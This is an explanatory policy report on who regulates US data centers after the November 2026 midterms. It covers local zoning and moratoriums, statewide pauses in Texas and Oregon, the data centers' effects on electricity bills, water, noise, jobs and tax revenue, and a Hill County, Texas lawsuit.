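# Data center regulation after the November 2026 US midterms: the move from towns to states

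## Who decides whether a data center gets built?

No single authority in the United States licenses data centers, which are buildings or campuses of servers with their power and cooling. City councils, county boards, utilities, state agencies and legislatures each have authority over part of the decision. Ordinary internet services have run on data centers for decades, but demand has grown quickly of late. Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, attributes the growth to generative AI, cryptocurrency and cloud storage. In 2025 and 2026, hundreds of towns and counties used their authority to pause or ban data centers, and in the summer of 2026 state governments began to use theirs.

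Engineers measure a data center's size in megawatts because floor area is a poor guide to what goes on inside. Meta's Prometheus AI cluster in Ohio had about 631 megawatts of IT power in July 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates. IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment draw, excluding cooling. An average American household uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 1.2 kilowatts around the clock. At full load, the computing equipment at Prometheus therefore draws as much power as about 525,000 homes, in a state with fewer than five million households. The industry calls a very large site like this, built for one of the biggest technology companies, a hyperscale data center.

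### One project and its approvals

A hypothetical 500-megawatt data center would use enough power for about 400,000 homes, by the same calculation. Its developer would need land, a grid connection, environmental permits, water and, nearly always, some tax relief. Developers pursue several of these at once, and the details vary by state, but land usually comes first.

Zoning is the local law that sets what an owner may build on each parcel. Cities control it within their limits, and counties usually control it elsewhere. If the zoning code already allows data centers on the parcel, local staff check the plans against the code and no elected official votes. If it doesn't, the developer has to ask for a rezoning or a special permit, which typically requires a public hearing before a planning commission and then a vote of the city council or county board. A majority of that body can refuse the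 request or approve it over local opposition. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* describes how the County Commission of Box Elder, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre hyperscale project, more than twice the size of Manhattan, despite local protests. San Marcos, a city between Austin and San Antonio, made data centers ineligible under its zoning laws. According to *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (Hallas, 2026), it was the first Texas city to do so, and a state senator, Paul Bettencourt, promptly began fighting the ban.

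Much rural land in Texas isn't subject to this local veto, because counties have almost no zoning power and nobody else zones it. Before Texans elected her governor in November 2026, Gina Hinojosa complained in an interview that many developers had come to rural Texas, "where they're outside of zoning restrictions" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Post-election data centers*). On such land, the 500-megawatt project could be built without a zoning vote.

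The developer next needs electricity, and the town usually has little say in this step. The developer applies to the local utility for interconnection, in which the utility or grid operator studies and approves a new connection. A data center this size is a large load, meaning a customer big enough to need its own grid study (often 75 megawatts or more). Engineers work out whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can carry the new demand and, if not, what needs to be built. The state's utility commission regulates the utility, sets its rates and the terms on which it serves large customers, and in many states also rules on new power lines. Utilities rarely refuse outright, because they generally have a duty to serve the customers in their territory. They more often delay, and a wait of seven years for a substation is in practice a refusal.

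A governor can also order that kind of delay. In Texas, two bodies are in charge of this step: the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), which regulates electricity, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott directed both to hold all pending approvals while they audited every data center in the interconnection process, according to a client note from the law firm Jones Day, *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026).

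The state environment agency issues the air and stormwater permits. Even a data center that takes all its everyday power from the grid keeps backup generators, usually diesel, for outages. A 500-megawatt site would need about two hundred 2.5-megawatt generators to cover its full load, and their exhaust requires an air permit. Clearing and grading the land requires a stormwater permit because rain washes soil off a bare site. Some developers install their own gas turbines rather than keep waiting for the grid. This bypasses the utility commission but requires a much more demanding air permit from the environment agency.

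Agency staff ordinarily judge a permit application by whether it meets pollution standards, not by whether the project is a good idea. But in October 2026, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered the state's Department of Environmental Quality to stop approving air and water pollution permits for new data centers and expansions until July 2027, as reported in The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026).

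Cooling water usually comes from a city utility or a special water district, whose managers can often cap the volume or refuse service, especially to sites outside city limits. In many states, a developer who wants to drill wells or draw from a river instead needs a permit or a water right, commonly from a state agency. The power to refuse water matters less for data centers that recirculate their water or cool with air, which need far less water but generally use more electricity.

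Developers can build without tax relief, so it is not strictly an approval. Legislatures in many states exempt servers from sales tax, and counties, cities and sometimes school districts reduce property tax for a period of years. When a site holds billions of dollars' worth of chips that the owner will replace every few years, the sales tax exemption may well determine which state gets the project, so officials can use it to bargain.

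Several bodies can each stop the 500-megawatt project or delay it for years, but none can get it built alone. If a county board refuses, the developer can try the next county, but if a governor shuts the grid queue or the permit office, the developer would have to look outside the state. A state's approval doesn't oblige a county to rezone land unless the legislature has passed a law requiring it.

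### Pauses, bans and where the power comes from

A moratorium is a temporary legal stop on accepting, processing or approving new projects. A ban, such as the one San Marcos adopted, lasts until somebody repeals it. Politicians use the words loosely. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Hinojosa called in July for a ban on new approvals until the legislature had passed new laws, and that she also pledged an "immediate moratorium". Her proposed ban would be a moratorium because it would end when the new laws passed.

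A de facto moratorium occurs when an agency halts construction by withholding a needed permit, even though no law or order forbids building. Oregon's is the clearest case, and DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* uses that term for it. Kotek asked one agency to stop issuing a permit that builders need. Developers who already hold the permits can still build, as can those whose designs need no new permit. In court, a developer would argue that the agency may not delay action on a complete application, rather than that a council lacked the authority to pass a moratorium, as they would in a suit against a town.

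Towns and counties have only the powers that their states give them. Under home rule, a state lets a city or county make its own local laws without new permission for each one. A local government without home rule needs a specific state statute that lets it act. A higher level of government can also override or forbid the rules of a lower one, which is called preemption. In the San Marcos dispute, the city used its zoning power, and its opponents can ask whether Texas law lets a city use that power to shut out a whole industry.

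A legislature preempts towns when it takes a power away from them, for example by forbidding them to ban data centers. Most statewide pauses don't do this. If a governor stops issuing air permits, towns keep every power they had, though a town that wants a data center can no longer get one.

### The claim that states have taken over

On November 6, 2026, three days after the midterm elections, The Insider published the claim that regulating data centers is now a matter for states and no longer for individual towns. The election results lend this some support. Democrats who campaigned on hard limits ended long Republican control of the governor's office in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all data center hot spots, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Bickerton cites a CNN figure that about a quarter of the AI construction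 planned in the US is due to take place in Texas. Before the vote, The Information's *Candidates Backing Data Center Pauses Could Win* had identified governor as the office with the most demonstrated power to limit data centers broadly.

The claim has at least three readings, however, and they need different evidence.

The weakest reading of the move from towns to states is that states act more than they used to, which was true well before the election. Legislators across all 50 states introduced more than 200 bills to regulate data centers in 2025, and more than 40 became law, according to *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale. The bills cover energy prices, water, labor standards and national security as well as siting, and many would not stop a data center from being built. *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026) drew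 on a University of Virginia review of more than 700 federal, state and local policies and found a shift from aggressive incentives to scrutiny and restriction. More governors were also changing their stances or taking steps to restrict data centers as the midterms neared, according to the Associated Press' *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026). Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order that imposed a temporary moratorium on new construction, and Abbott and Kotek followed with narrower measures.

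More state action doesn't establish that states now decide instead of towns, because towns might be acting more at the same time, and in the summer of 2026 they were. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported in early August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new construction. Aton's conclusion was close to the opposite of The Insider's. Governors and state lawmakers were hesitating to follow New York, and local officials were taking the lead. Each account may have been right at the time, since much changed between August and November, including Kotek's order and three new governors, but nothing in those months took away county boards' power to vote on zoning.

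A state could take the decision away from a town by forcing a data center on it after it had refused, which would require preemption. A state could also block a data center that a town wanted, and Oregon has done something very like this by pausing permits. County and city leaders there said the pause could cost them millions of dollars, and rural leaders said it had blindsided them, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). For those places, the state did decide. The order didn't change much for Oregon towns that don't want a data center, since they could already refuse one and still can. A state pause can override a town's approval but not its refusal, so the claim that towns have lost the decision looks half right at most.

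Some people argue that states ought to regulate data centers, and they have a decent case. Power lines and rivers cross county borders, the cost of new grid equipment can spread to customers who live nowhere near the site, and a developer that one county rejects can pit it against the next. A county board with a handful of staff is also in a weak position to negotiate with one of the largest companies in the world. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against unchecked data center growth, has published a list of state and regional measures for stopping or slowing that growth, ordered roughly from most to least powerful. The case for local control is that the noise, the lost farmland and the tax revenue all fall in one place, and that a statewide rule treats a county desperate for revenue the same as a crowded suburb.

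Party affiliation is a poor predictor of these views. In August, President Donald Trump called the Texas pause a mistake, saying "there are other communities that want it" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). His argument supports local choice, at least for communities that want data centers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in May that Rena Schroeder, a Republican in Falls County, Texas, wanted her party's state convention to back a data center ban. Her precinct meeting would accept only regulations, so she left the party.

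Hinojosa wants a statewide stop until the legislature acts, but in an interview that Reece quotes, she said her policy's priority was to give Texans "a seat at the table", because communities have different needs and currently have no say. If she means it, the state would be using its power to give some of it to local communities, and her election would be weak evidence that towns no longer matter.

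## Do data centers raise electricity bills, drain water and create jobs?

Town boards and governors who restrict data centers mostly give the same reasons. They expect higher electricity bills, water shortages, noise and exhaust, and they doubt that the site will employ many people once it opens. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes bipartisan worries about rates, water and jobs. Developers and building unions answer that data centers bring work and tax revenue and can lower other customers' bills. Who is right depends a good deal on the place and, for electricity, on the year.

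### How one data center changes a household's bill

Much of an electricity bill pays for things that cost the same however much power people use, such as poles, wires and existing power plants. Suppose a utility spends $800 million a year on these and sells 10 million megawatt-hours. It has to charge $80 per megawatt-hour to cover them, plus the cost of fuel. A new 500-megawatt data center running at 80 percent of its maximum adds about 3.5 million megawatt-hours of sales. If the utility needs only $100 million a year of new equipment to serve it, the utility can spread $900 million over 13.5 million megawatt-hours, which comes to about $67 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year saves about $140.

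But if the grid has no spare capacity, the utility might have to spend $400 million a year on a new power plant and a long transmission line. The charge would then rise to about $89 per megawatt-hour, and the same household would pay about $93 more a year. The household's bill would stay the same if the new costs were $280 million a year, which is what the data center would pay at the old rate of $80 per megawatt-hour.

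Both results assume that the data center pays the same rate as everyone else. If the utility attracts it with a special rate of $20, the data center contributes $70 million a year, which doesn't cover even the cheap $100 million of equipment. Other customers pay the difference, about $32 a year per household. A state can instead require the data center to pay the full cost of serving it.

A data center can raise bills even if its own utility builds nothing. Some regions hold auctions for capacity, which is a commitment by a power plant's owner to have the plant available in some future year. The most expensive plant needed sets the price for all of them. For example, a region that needs 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day pays $3.65 billion a year. If a new data center adds 500 megawatts and the region has to accept a plant whose owner bids $110, the yearly cost rises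 by $385 million. The data center pays about $20 million of that for its own capacity. Other customers, some of them several states away, pay the remaining $365 million even though their own demand hasn't changed.

### Capacity costs in the mid-Atlantic

Something like this has happened in PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio. Capacity there cost $28.92 per megawatt-day before June 2025 and $269.92 afterwards, according to comments by the Joint Consumer Advocates (2026), state offices that represent ratepayers (customers of regulated utilities). The price has stayed high in every auction since, while PJM's forecast of data center demand has nearly tripled.

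| Year of delivery, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Data center demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $270 | 7,927 MW |
| 2026–27 | $329 | 11,993 MW |
| 2027–28 | about $334 | 17,071 MW |
| 2028–29 | about $325 | 21,470 MW |

Supply remained short despite the small dip in the last row. The auction cleared at a price cap that federal regulators had approved, and PJM still ended up 6,831 megawatts below its reliability requirement, BTW Media reported. The price in an earlier auction would have reached nearly $530 without the temporary cap, which Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro negotiated, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026). Google's charitable arm supported this Columbia University review of the research.

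Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates what each capacity auction would have cost without demand from data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion to that demand over the four auctions, or 46.2 percent of all capacity charges. Some of that isn't on customers' bills yet, because charges from the latest auction begin in June 2028. The auction totals also overstate what customers pay, because some utilities own their capacity or buy it under separate contracts.

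The monitor's estimate for the first seven months of 2026 was $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent of the wholesale price of power, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). At that rate, a household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $110 a year if its supplier passed on the full amount. The estimate excludes any effect data centers had on the price of energy itself or the cost of transmission lines, so their total effect could be larger.

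Data centers can't account for the whole rise in PJM's prices, though. Wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up $38.34 from a year earlier. Energy costs, which are separate from capacity costs, made up $23.47 of that increase. The wholesale price averaged $191 in January. Data centers run all day and probably pushed energy prices up somewhat, but Monitoring Analytics didn't estimate by how much. It also noted that data centers hadn't caused all of the increase in capacity costs.

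Most of the capacity charges are for data centers that don't exist yet. In the auction for 2027–28, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, about $6.2 billion of it for sites that developers hadn't built, according to Utility Dive. If those projects are never built, customers will have paid plant owners for capacity that nobody needed.

This looked more likely by November 2026. Utilities in the region had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and Jefferies analysts estimated that PJM's planned special purchase of 6,800 megawatts of power supply could shrink to as little as 630 (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Later that month, the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had cut data centers from the forecast, arguing that going ahead could cost consumers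 billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

Some analysts put most of the blame on PJM. A team at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy data to industry clients, spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. Its report, *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), estimates that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

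This doesn't really contradict the monitor. When supply is tight, either a few thousand megawatts less demand or a few thousand more supply would bring the price down sharply, so the same high price can have two causes. The distinction matters for policy because, if Boswall and colleagues are right, PJM could save households a lot of money without anyone stopping a data center.

High prices are supposed to fix the shortage by attracting new power plants, but so far they haven't attracted enough. Until more arrive, much of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, points to obstacles outside the market that slow new supply. Meanwhile, PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030.

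### Studies that found falling prices

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared US states between 2019 and 2024. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where it shrank, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. This relationship was among the most stable in the researchers' regressions, which controlled for other influences on price. A 10% increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower.

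The likely explanation is the cheap case in the example above. Utilities spent heavily on their grids in those years, but mostly to replace old equipment that they would have had to replace anyway. As sales grew, more customers shared that cost.

This result is a poor guide to what a New Jersey household pays in 2026, because the data stop in 2024 and PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Rivera Rivota and colleagues point out that prices rose in 2025 in both Virginia and Texas, where real prices had earlier fallen. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, also notes that a recent Berkeley study found the same pattern everywhere except in the PJM region. Berkeley's result and the monitor's are therefore compatible, since growth in demand became expensive only where the grid had run out of spare capacity.

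Another limitation of the Berkeley analysis is that it uses the average retail price across all customers, which can fall without households paying less, because large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour. If a state sells 10 million megawatt-hours at an average of $130 per megawatt-hour, and a data center then buys 2 million more at $70, the state's average falls to $120 even though household rates haven't changed. Between 2019 and 2024, residential rates rose by 27 percent, against 19 percent for commercial and industrial customers. Cause and effect may also be partly reversed, because developers of buildings that use a lot of power look for states with cheap electricity.

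Data center load growth could raise or lower retail electricity prices, and the outcome is "not preordained," according to Wiser (2025) in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, a presentation of Berkeley's joint work with Brattle.

Studies of smaller areas are less favorable to data centers. A Georgia Tech working paper that E3 cites found a small average increase in retail rates in a subset of US counties after their first data center arrived. Another analysis, which Rivera Rivota and colleagues review, found wholesale prices up to 20 percent higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away. However, few households pay the wholesale price at their nearest substation, because utilities tend to average their costs over a whole service area.

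The industry's best evidence is a study, also covered in the Columbia review, of hyperscale data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. It found that the data centers either had no effect on other customers' rates or paid more than it cost to serve them. A typical 100-megawatt site paid a surplus of about $3.4 million in 2025, which the study projects will reach $6.1 million by 2030. The study also estimated that each extra gigawatt of data centers could cut household bills by 1 to 2 percent at Pacific Gas & Electric in California, whose grid runs at about 45 percent of capacity.

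Critics reply that such calculations miss costs that utilities charge to everybody. A data center may pay for its own substation while the utility classifies the larger transmission line that supplies it as a general improvement to reliability. A regulated utility also has a reason to build more because it earns a return on what it builds. Customers keep paying for that construction if the data center closes early or never opens. Confidential contracts also make it hard for outsiders to check whether a data center covers its costs.

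One analysis counted $4.3 billion of transmission projects in 2024 that connected data centers in seven PJM states, where utilities passed the costs on to ratepayers in general. Utilities recover these costs over decades, so the effect on any one year's bill is much smaller.

Virginia has probably had more experience with data centers than any other state. In 2024, the legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, concluded that data centers were paying the cost of serving them under the rates then in force. But they also estimated that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month, adjusted for inflation, to a typical household bill at Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, by 2040.

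Data centers do little to explain high bills in some other places. Residential electricity prices rose nationally more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, but some local costs have other causes, which a moratorium on data centers would not address. Wildfire costs add roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, and repairs after the 2024 winter storms cost the average Central Maine Power household about $20 a month.

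Higher electricity bills affect a wider area than any other harm in the debate. A town that turns down a data center still pays PJM's capacity price if the developer builds in the next county, and even a state can't fully protect its residents. If New Jersey banned data centers, its households would still pay more because of demand in Virginia.

### Water

Data centers used about 0.3 percent of the water that public systems supplied in the lower 48 states in 2023, according to an IEEE Spectrum figure in Hürriyet Daily News' *Data center battles marking politics worldwide*. Their share of electricity is about 4.5 percent, according to Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. The water figure predates much of the recent construction, so the share of water has probably grown. But even a share several times larger would not make data centers a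 leading cause of water shortage nationwide.

Data centers can still use a large share of a single town's water. In The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River in Oregon, Google's data centers used about 355 million gallons in 2021. That was 29 percent of all the water the city delivered, and about as much as 3,200 typical American households use in a year. Residents learned the figure only after The Oregonian had asked for it and the city had gone to court to keep it secret. In connection with its expansion, Google agreed to pay for about $28.5 million of water works and to transfer groundwater rights to the city. A large user can leave a town with better pipes and wells than it could have afforded alone, as long as the water source doesn't run out.

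Annual totals can also hide the days of highest water use. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when lawns and farms need it too, so a city manager needs to know the site's peak daily demand. Air cooling or recirculated water avoids most of this problem but uses more electricity, which shifts part of the burden from the town's wells to the regional grid.

Some water disputes also cross town lines. In southern New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex near the Mexican border. The state approved wells to supply it with millions of gallons of water. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, has challenged the approval, arguing that the state ignored the rules on public notice (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). After years of drought, farmers and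 ranchers in the area worry about their own water rights, but a city council can do little for them because it controls only its own water system.

### Air pollution and noise

A data center on grid power emits little on site. Its backup generators are dirty, but operators seldom run them except for tests, and Virginia's auditors found that they add little to regional air pollution. People who live next to a hundred or more generators may still have reason to object to the testing schedule.

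Sites that generate their own power, by contrast, may run their turbines day and night. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it ran gas turbines without permits to power its Colossus 2 data center near Memphis. The NAACP also alleges that the pollution affects nearby majority-Black communities. xAI is contesting the case, according to Hürriyet Daily News, so the harm is still only alleged.

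Turbine exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form ozone, often many miles downwind. The distant power plants that supply data centers also pollute. According to Levy, AI's demand for electricity has set off the largest construction boom in gas-fired power plants ever. A household may therefore breathe pollution from a plant that serves a data center in another county, and the carbon dioxide affects everyone. A town can't regulate pollution sources outside its borders, but a state environment agency at least has authority over the plants in its state.

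Noise is the most local of the complaints. It comes mostly from cooling fans, which run around the clock, and from generator tests. Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 65 decibels at 100 meters would fade to about 41 at 1,600 meters, roughly the level of a quiet room. Low-pitched hum carries farther and passes through walls more easily, and the noise from a row of fans along a building fades more slowly at first.

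Virginia's auditors found that about a third of the state's data centers were near residential areas. They considered the buildings largely incompatible with housing, partly because of noise. A local government with zoning power can deal with most of these problems by requiring distance from homes, sound walls or quieter fans. A statewide pause would address them less precisely.

### Jobs and tax revenue

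In August 2026 President Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor he would want a big data center because "the jobs are enormous". He has a point about the construction phase. Building trades unions have members on many of these projects, and national union leaders told the Associated Press that their ranks were growing faster than they had ever seen. Levy observes that union members often answer complaints at packed council meetings, which executives rarely do.

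Data centers employ far fewer people once they open than during construction. Virginia's auditors reported that about 1,500 people work on a typical large data center at the height of construction, which lasts a year or so, and that a 250,000-square-foot building then employs about 50 people full time, around half of them contractors. The auditors estimated that the industry supports about 74,000 jobs across Virginia, but that total includes jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending, and most of it comes from construction. Construction work can last for decades in a region that keeps building data centers. In a rural county that gets a single campus, most of the crews will leave when it is finished, and some of them will have come from elsewhere.

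Tax revenue is the stronger argument for a county. The auditors found that in the five Virginia localities with relatively mature data center markets, the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. The share was highest in Loudoun County, outside Washington, which taxes computer equipment as well as land and buildings. Data centers have expensive buildings and very expensive equipment but add almost no children to the local schools, so the county collects a lot of tax from them and spends little on them.

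Few places should expect to match the tax revenue of Loudoun, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Revenue elsewhere depends on the tax rate, how fast the equipment loses value and the incentives the county offered to attract the project. Servers depreciate within a few years, so revenue falls if the owner delays replacing them. A full tax exemption can leave a county with noise from the data center and little revenue. But for a rural county with a shrinking tax base, even a modest payment from one campus may exceed anything else on offer, and it's reasonable for its officials to want it.

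The gains and costs often go to different people. The host county collects most of the property tax, while everyone on the regional grid shares the increase in capacity prices, including towns that refused a data center. A county board that weighs only its own residents' interests could reasonably approve a project that leaves the region as a whole worse off or, because of concerns about noise or farmland, reject one that would have benefited the region.

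## What can a town or county do to stop a data center?

A local zoning vote can stop a project only if the code requires one, and many older codes don't mention data centers. A council can get around both problems with a moratorium, in which it stops taking applications, writes rules for data centers, and then reopens under the new rules. Aton reported in August that officials designed most local moratoriums as pauses of this kind, not outright bans.

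### How a moratorium works

Local governments usually pause data center development in response to a proposal. Salt Lake City's council imposed a 180-day pause after a developer proposed a data center on the west side, according to KSL's *Salt Lake City passes 6-month pause on data centers, seeks future adjustments*. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium in November, when it had no applications for what it calls "mega data centers," according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Acting this early is legally safer because no developer has yet spent money relying on the old rules.

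State law determines what the council has to do next. North Carolina requires the ordinance to describe the problem, explain why milder measures won't solve it, set an end date and give a schedule for the work. California lets a council adopt an urgent moratorium without the usual notice, but only if the council finds an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare and approves the moratorium by a four-fifths vote. The moratorium lasts 45 days unless the council extends it. A council that skips a required hearing or finding gives developers easy grounds to sue.

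In Northampton, Massachusetts, the city council formed a study committee in October. The planning board and a council committee then recommended a one-year pause to the full council (Cammalleri 2026, *Northampton data center moratorium*). Fort Worth is taking longer. Its council took a first vote in August on a 90-day halt that would begin only in February, which leaves developers about six months to file under the old rules (Lopez 2026, *Data center moratorium takes first steps*).

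Moratoriums vary widely in length. Milton, Georgia, adopted one of 30 days (WSB-TV, 2026, *Metro area city council votes unanimously to enact 30-day data center moratorium*), while Easthampton's, at 18 months, is one of the longest (Ferland, 2026, *Easthampton approves 18-month moratorium on data centers*). A short pause may not leave enough time to write the rules. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August. On November 9 its council debated the proposed zoning for more than three hours and sent part of it back to the planning commission.

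A long pause carries more legal risk. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property, for which the government would have to pay. But it suggested that courts be more skeptical of moratoriums longer than a year.

Most moratoriums end on a fixed date or when the council adopts permanent rules, whichever comes first. If the council adopts no new rules and doesn't extend the moratorium, the old zoning code applies again.

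### Three moratoriums compared

Oklahoma City, its suburb Edmond, and the small Illinois city of Mattoon have each written their moratorium differently. The table draws on City of Oklahoma City's *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026), City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) and, for Edmond, Greenwood.

| | Oklahoma City | Mattoon | Edmond |
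|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | April 21, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | November 9, 2026 (extension) |
| Projects covered | New data centers and expansions | New data centers over 21,780 square feet | New data centers and expansions |
| What stops | Accepting and processing applications; issuing rezonings and permits | Accepting new applications | Accepting rezoning and building-permit applications |
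| Area | Inside city limits | The city and up to 1.5 miles beyond it | Inside city limits |
| End | December 31, 2026, or earlier if new zoning rules pass | Renews yearly until the council acts | June 30, 2027 |

Mattoon's moratorium differs most from the usual pattern because it keeps developers out unless the council acts, which makes it close to a ban in practice. In Oklahoma City, developers can apply again after the end of the year unless the council acts before then.

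Mattoon's size limit is half an acre, less than a tenth the size of the 250,000-square-foot building that Virginia's auditors used as an example. It exempts a small server room but would apply to almost any commercial data center. However, a building just under the limit could draw several megawatts if its owner filled it with AI servers. A limit in megawatts would control power use more directly.

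Oklahoma City's pause is due to expire six months before Edmond's. Unless Oklahoma City extends it or adopts strict rules, a developer blocked in Edmond could apply a few miles south in January.

### How many places have acted

At the end of June 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported more than 300 temporary and permanent bans or moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority of them from 2026. By August 10, The Information had counted more than 500 jurisdictions that banned or restricted new data centers, and Heatmap News had counted more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states, according to *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026). The newest total is from October 7, when *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (KGTV, 2026) reported that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed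 a moratorium or a ban.

The October figure covers only moratoriums and bans, while the August totals also include other restrictions, such as tighter zoning, so the lower October figure doesn't show that towns were backing down. A count of laws can also include the same town twice, for instance when it passes a pause and later a permanent rule. A running total may still include pauses that have ended, such as Milton's 30-day pause in June, so none of these figures necessarily gives the number in force today.

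Growth is easier to judge within a single count. Local governments passed nearly 190 of the 530 laws Heatmap counted after June 1, more than a third of the total in about ten weeks. The Information counted over 150 local bans in July alone.

Even so, 500 is a little over 1 percent of the roughly 39,000 county, city and township governments in the United States. Most of the others have probably never received a data center proposal.

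### What a moratorium can't reach

New rules often don't apply to projects that are already under way. Officials judge a vested application, meaning one filed before a rule changed, under the old rule. Some states protect an application once it is complete, while others protect a developer only after it has a permit and has spent substantial money. When Charlotte's council voted for a 150-day moratorium in June, it was warned that stopping projects already under way could lead to serious legal consequences at taxpayers' expense, according to WSOC TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026).

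Oklahoma City exempted two pending rezoning cases from its moratorium. It may not have had to, because a rezoning request doesn't usually give the developer a vested right when the council is free to refuse it. Exemptions like these can leave the project that prompted a moratorium outside its reach.

A developer can also go to the next town. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that restrictions are mostly in metropolitan areas, though more of the new facilities are going to rural areas. If a neighboring county approves the project, the town that refused it gets none of the property tax and may still share an aquifer with the data center and get some of its truck traffic. Mattoon's authority over land up to 1.5 miles beyond its limits helps a little, but a developer can easily build a large campus farther out.

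A town also doesn't set electricity rates unless it owns the utility. Northampton's councilors debated adding limits on electricity use to their moratorium. Such a limit can keep a large data center out of the city, but it can't protect residents from regional grid costs.

### Hill County, Texas

Some counties have no zoning power. On May 12, 2026, the commissioners of Hill County, a rural county south of Fort Worth, voted 3–2 for a one-year pause on new data centers, power plants and large battery sites outside city limits. The pause appears to have been the first data center moratorium by a Texas county. The county attorney, David Holmes, advised the commissioners that they had no authority to impose it. Lakelander (2026) reported that he cited a state attorney general's opinion on solar farms, which he called "very analogous".

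Two weeks later, the developer RCM Hill sued the county and three of its officials for more than $100 million. The company had contracts to buy over 800 acres for a 1,235-megawatt data center. It also had a letter from the county judge, who heads the commissioners, confirming that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permit. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) argues that a Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives it, expressly or by necessary implication, and that courts resolve any reasonable doubt about those powers against the county. Home-rule cities have much broader powers.

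The moratorium could have done a lot of damage even if it was illegal. RCM Hill had agreed to pay roughly $100,000 an acre for land mostly appraised at $7,100, a price that makes sense only for a data center. It also needed a place in Batch Zero, a one-time study in which ERCOT, the grid operator, allocates power to a group of large projects. To stay eligible, the company had to attest by July 10 that it held every discretionary local approval or didn't need any. It said it could attest to neither while the moratorium stood, and that losing its place would delay the project by a year or more. The company is seeking damages and this is its own account, but if it has the rule right, a county with no zoning power could still have blocked the project at the state level.

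On June 4, with the lawsuit still active, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium. They replaced it with a review that requires developers to report expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects and to notify nearby residents, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The county judge, Shane Brassell, told Goldenstein (2026) that he still considered the moratorium a success because some of the "less desirable" projects had left and the county had gained time to write its checklist.

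The law firm K&L Gates concluded in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the county's quick repeal appeared to validate the developer's view of county power. That is probably right, although a repeal under threat of a $100 million claim doesn't settle the question as a court ruling would. By March, the attorneys for two other counties, Hood and Delta, had asked the state attorney general whether counties may impose such moratoriums, according to a notice from the Texas Secretary of State.

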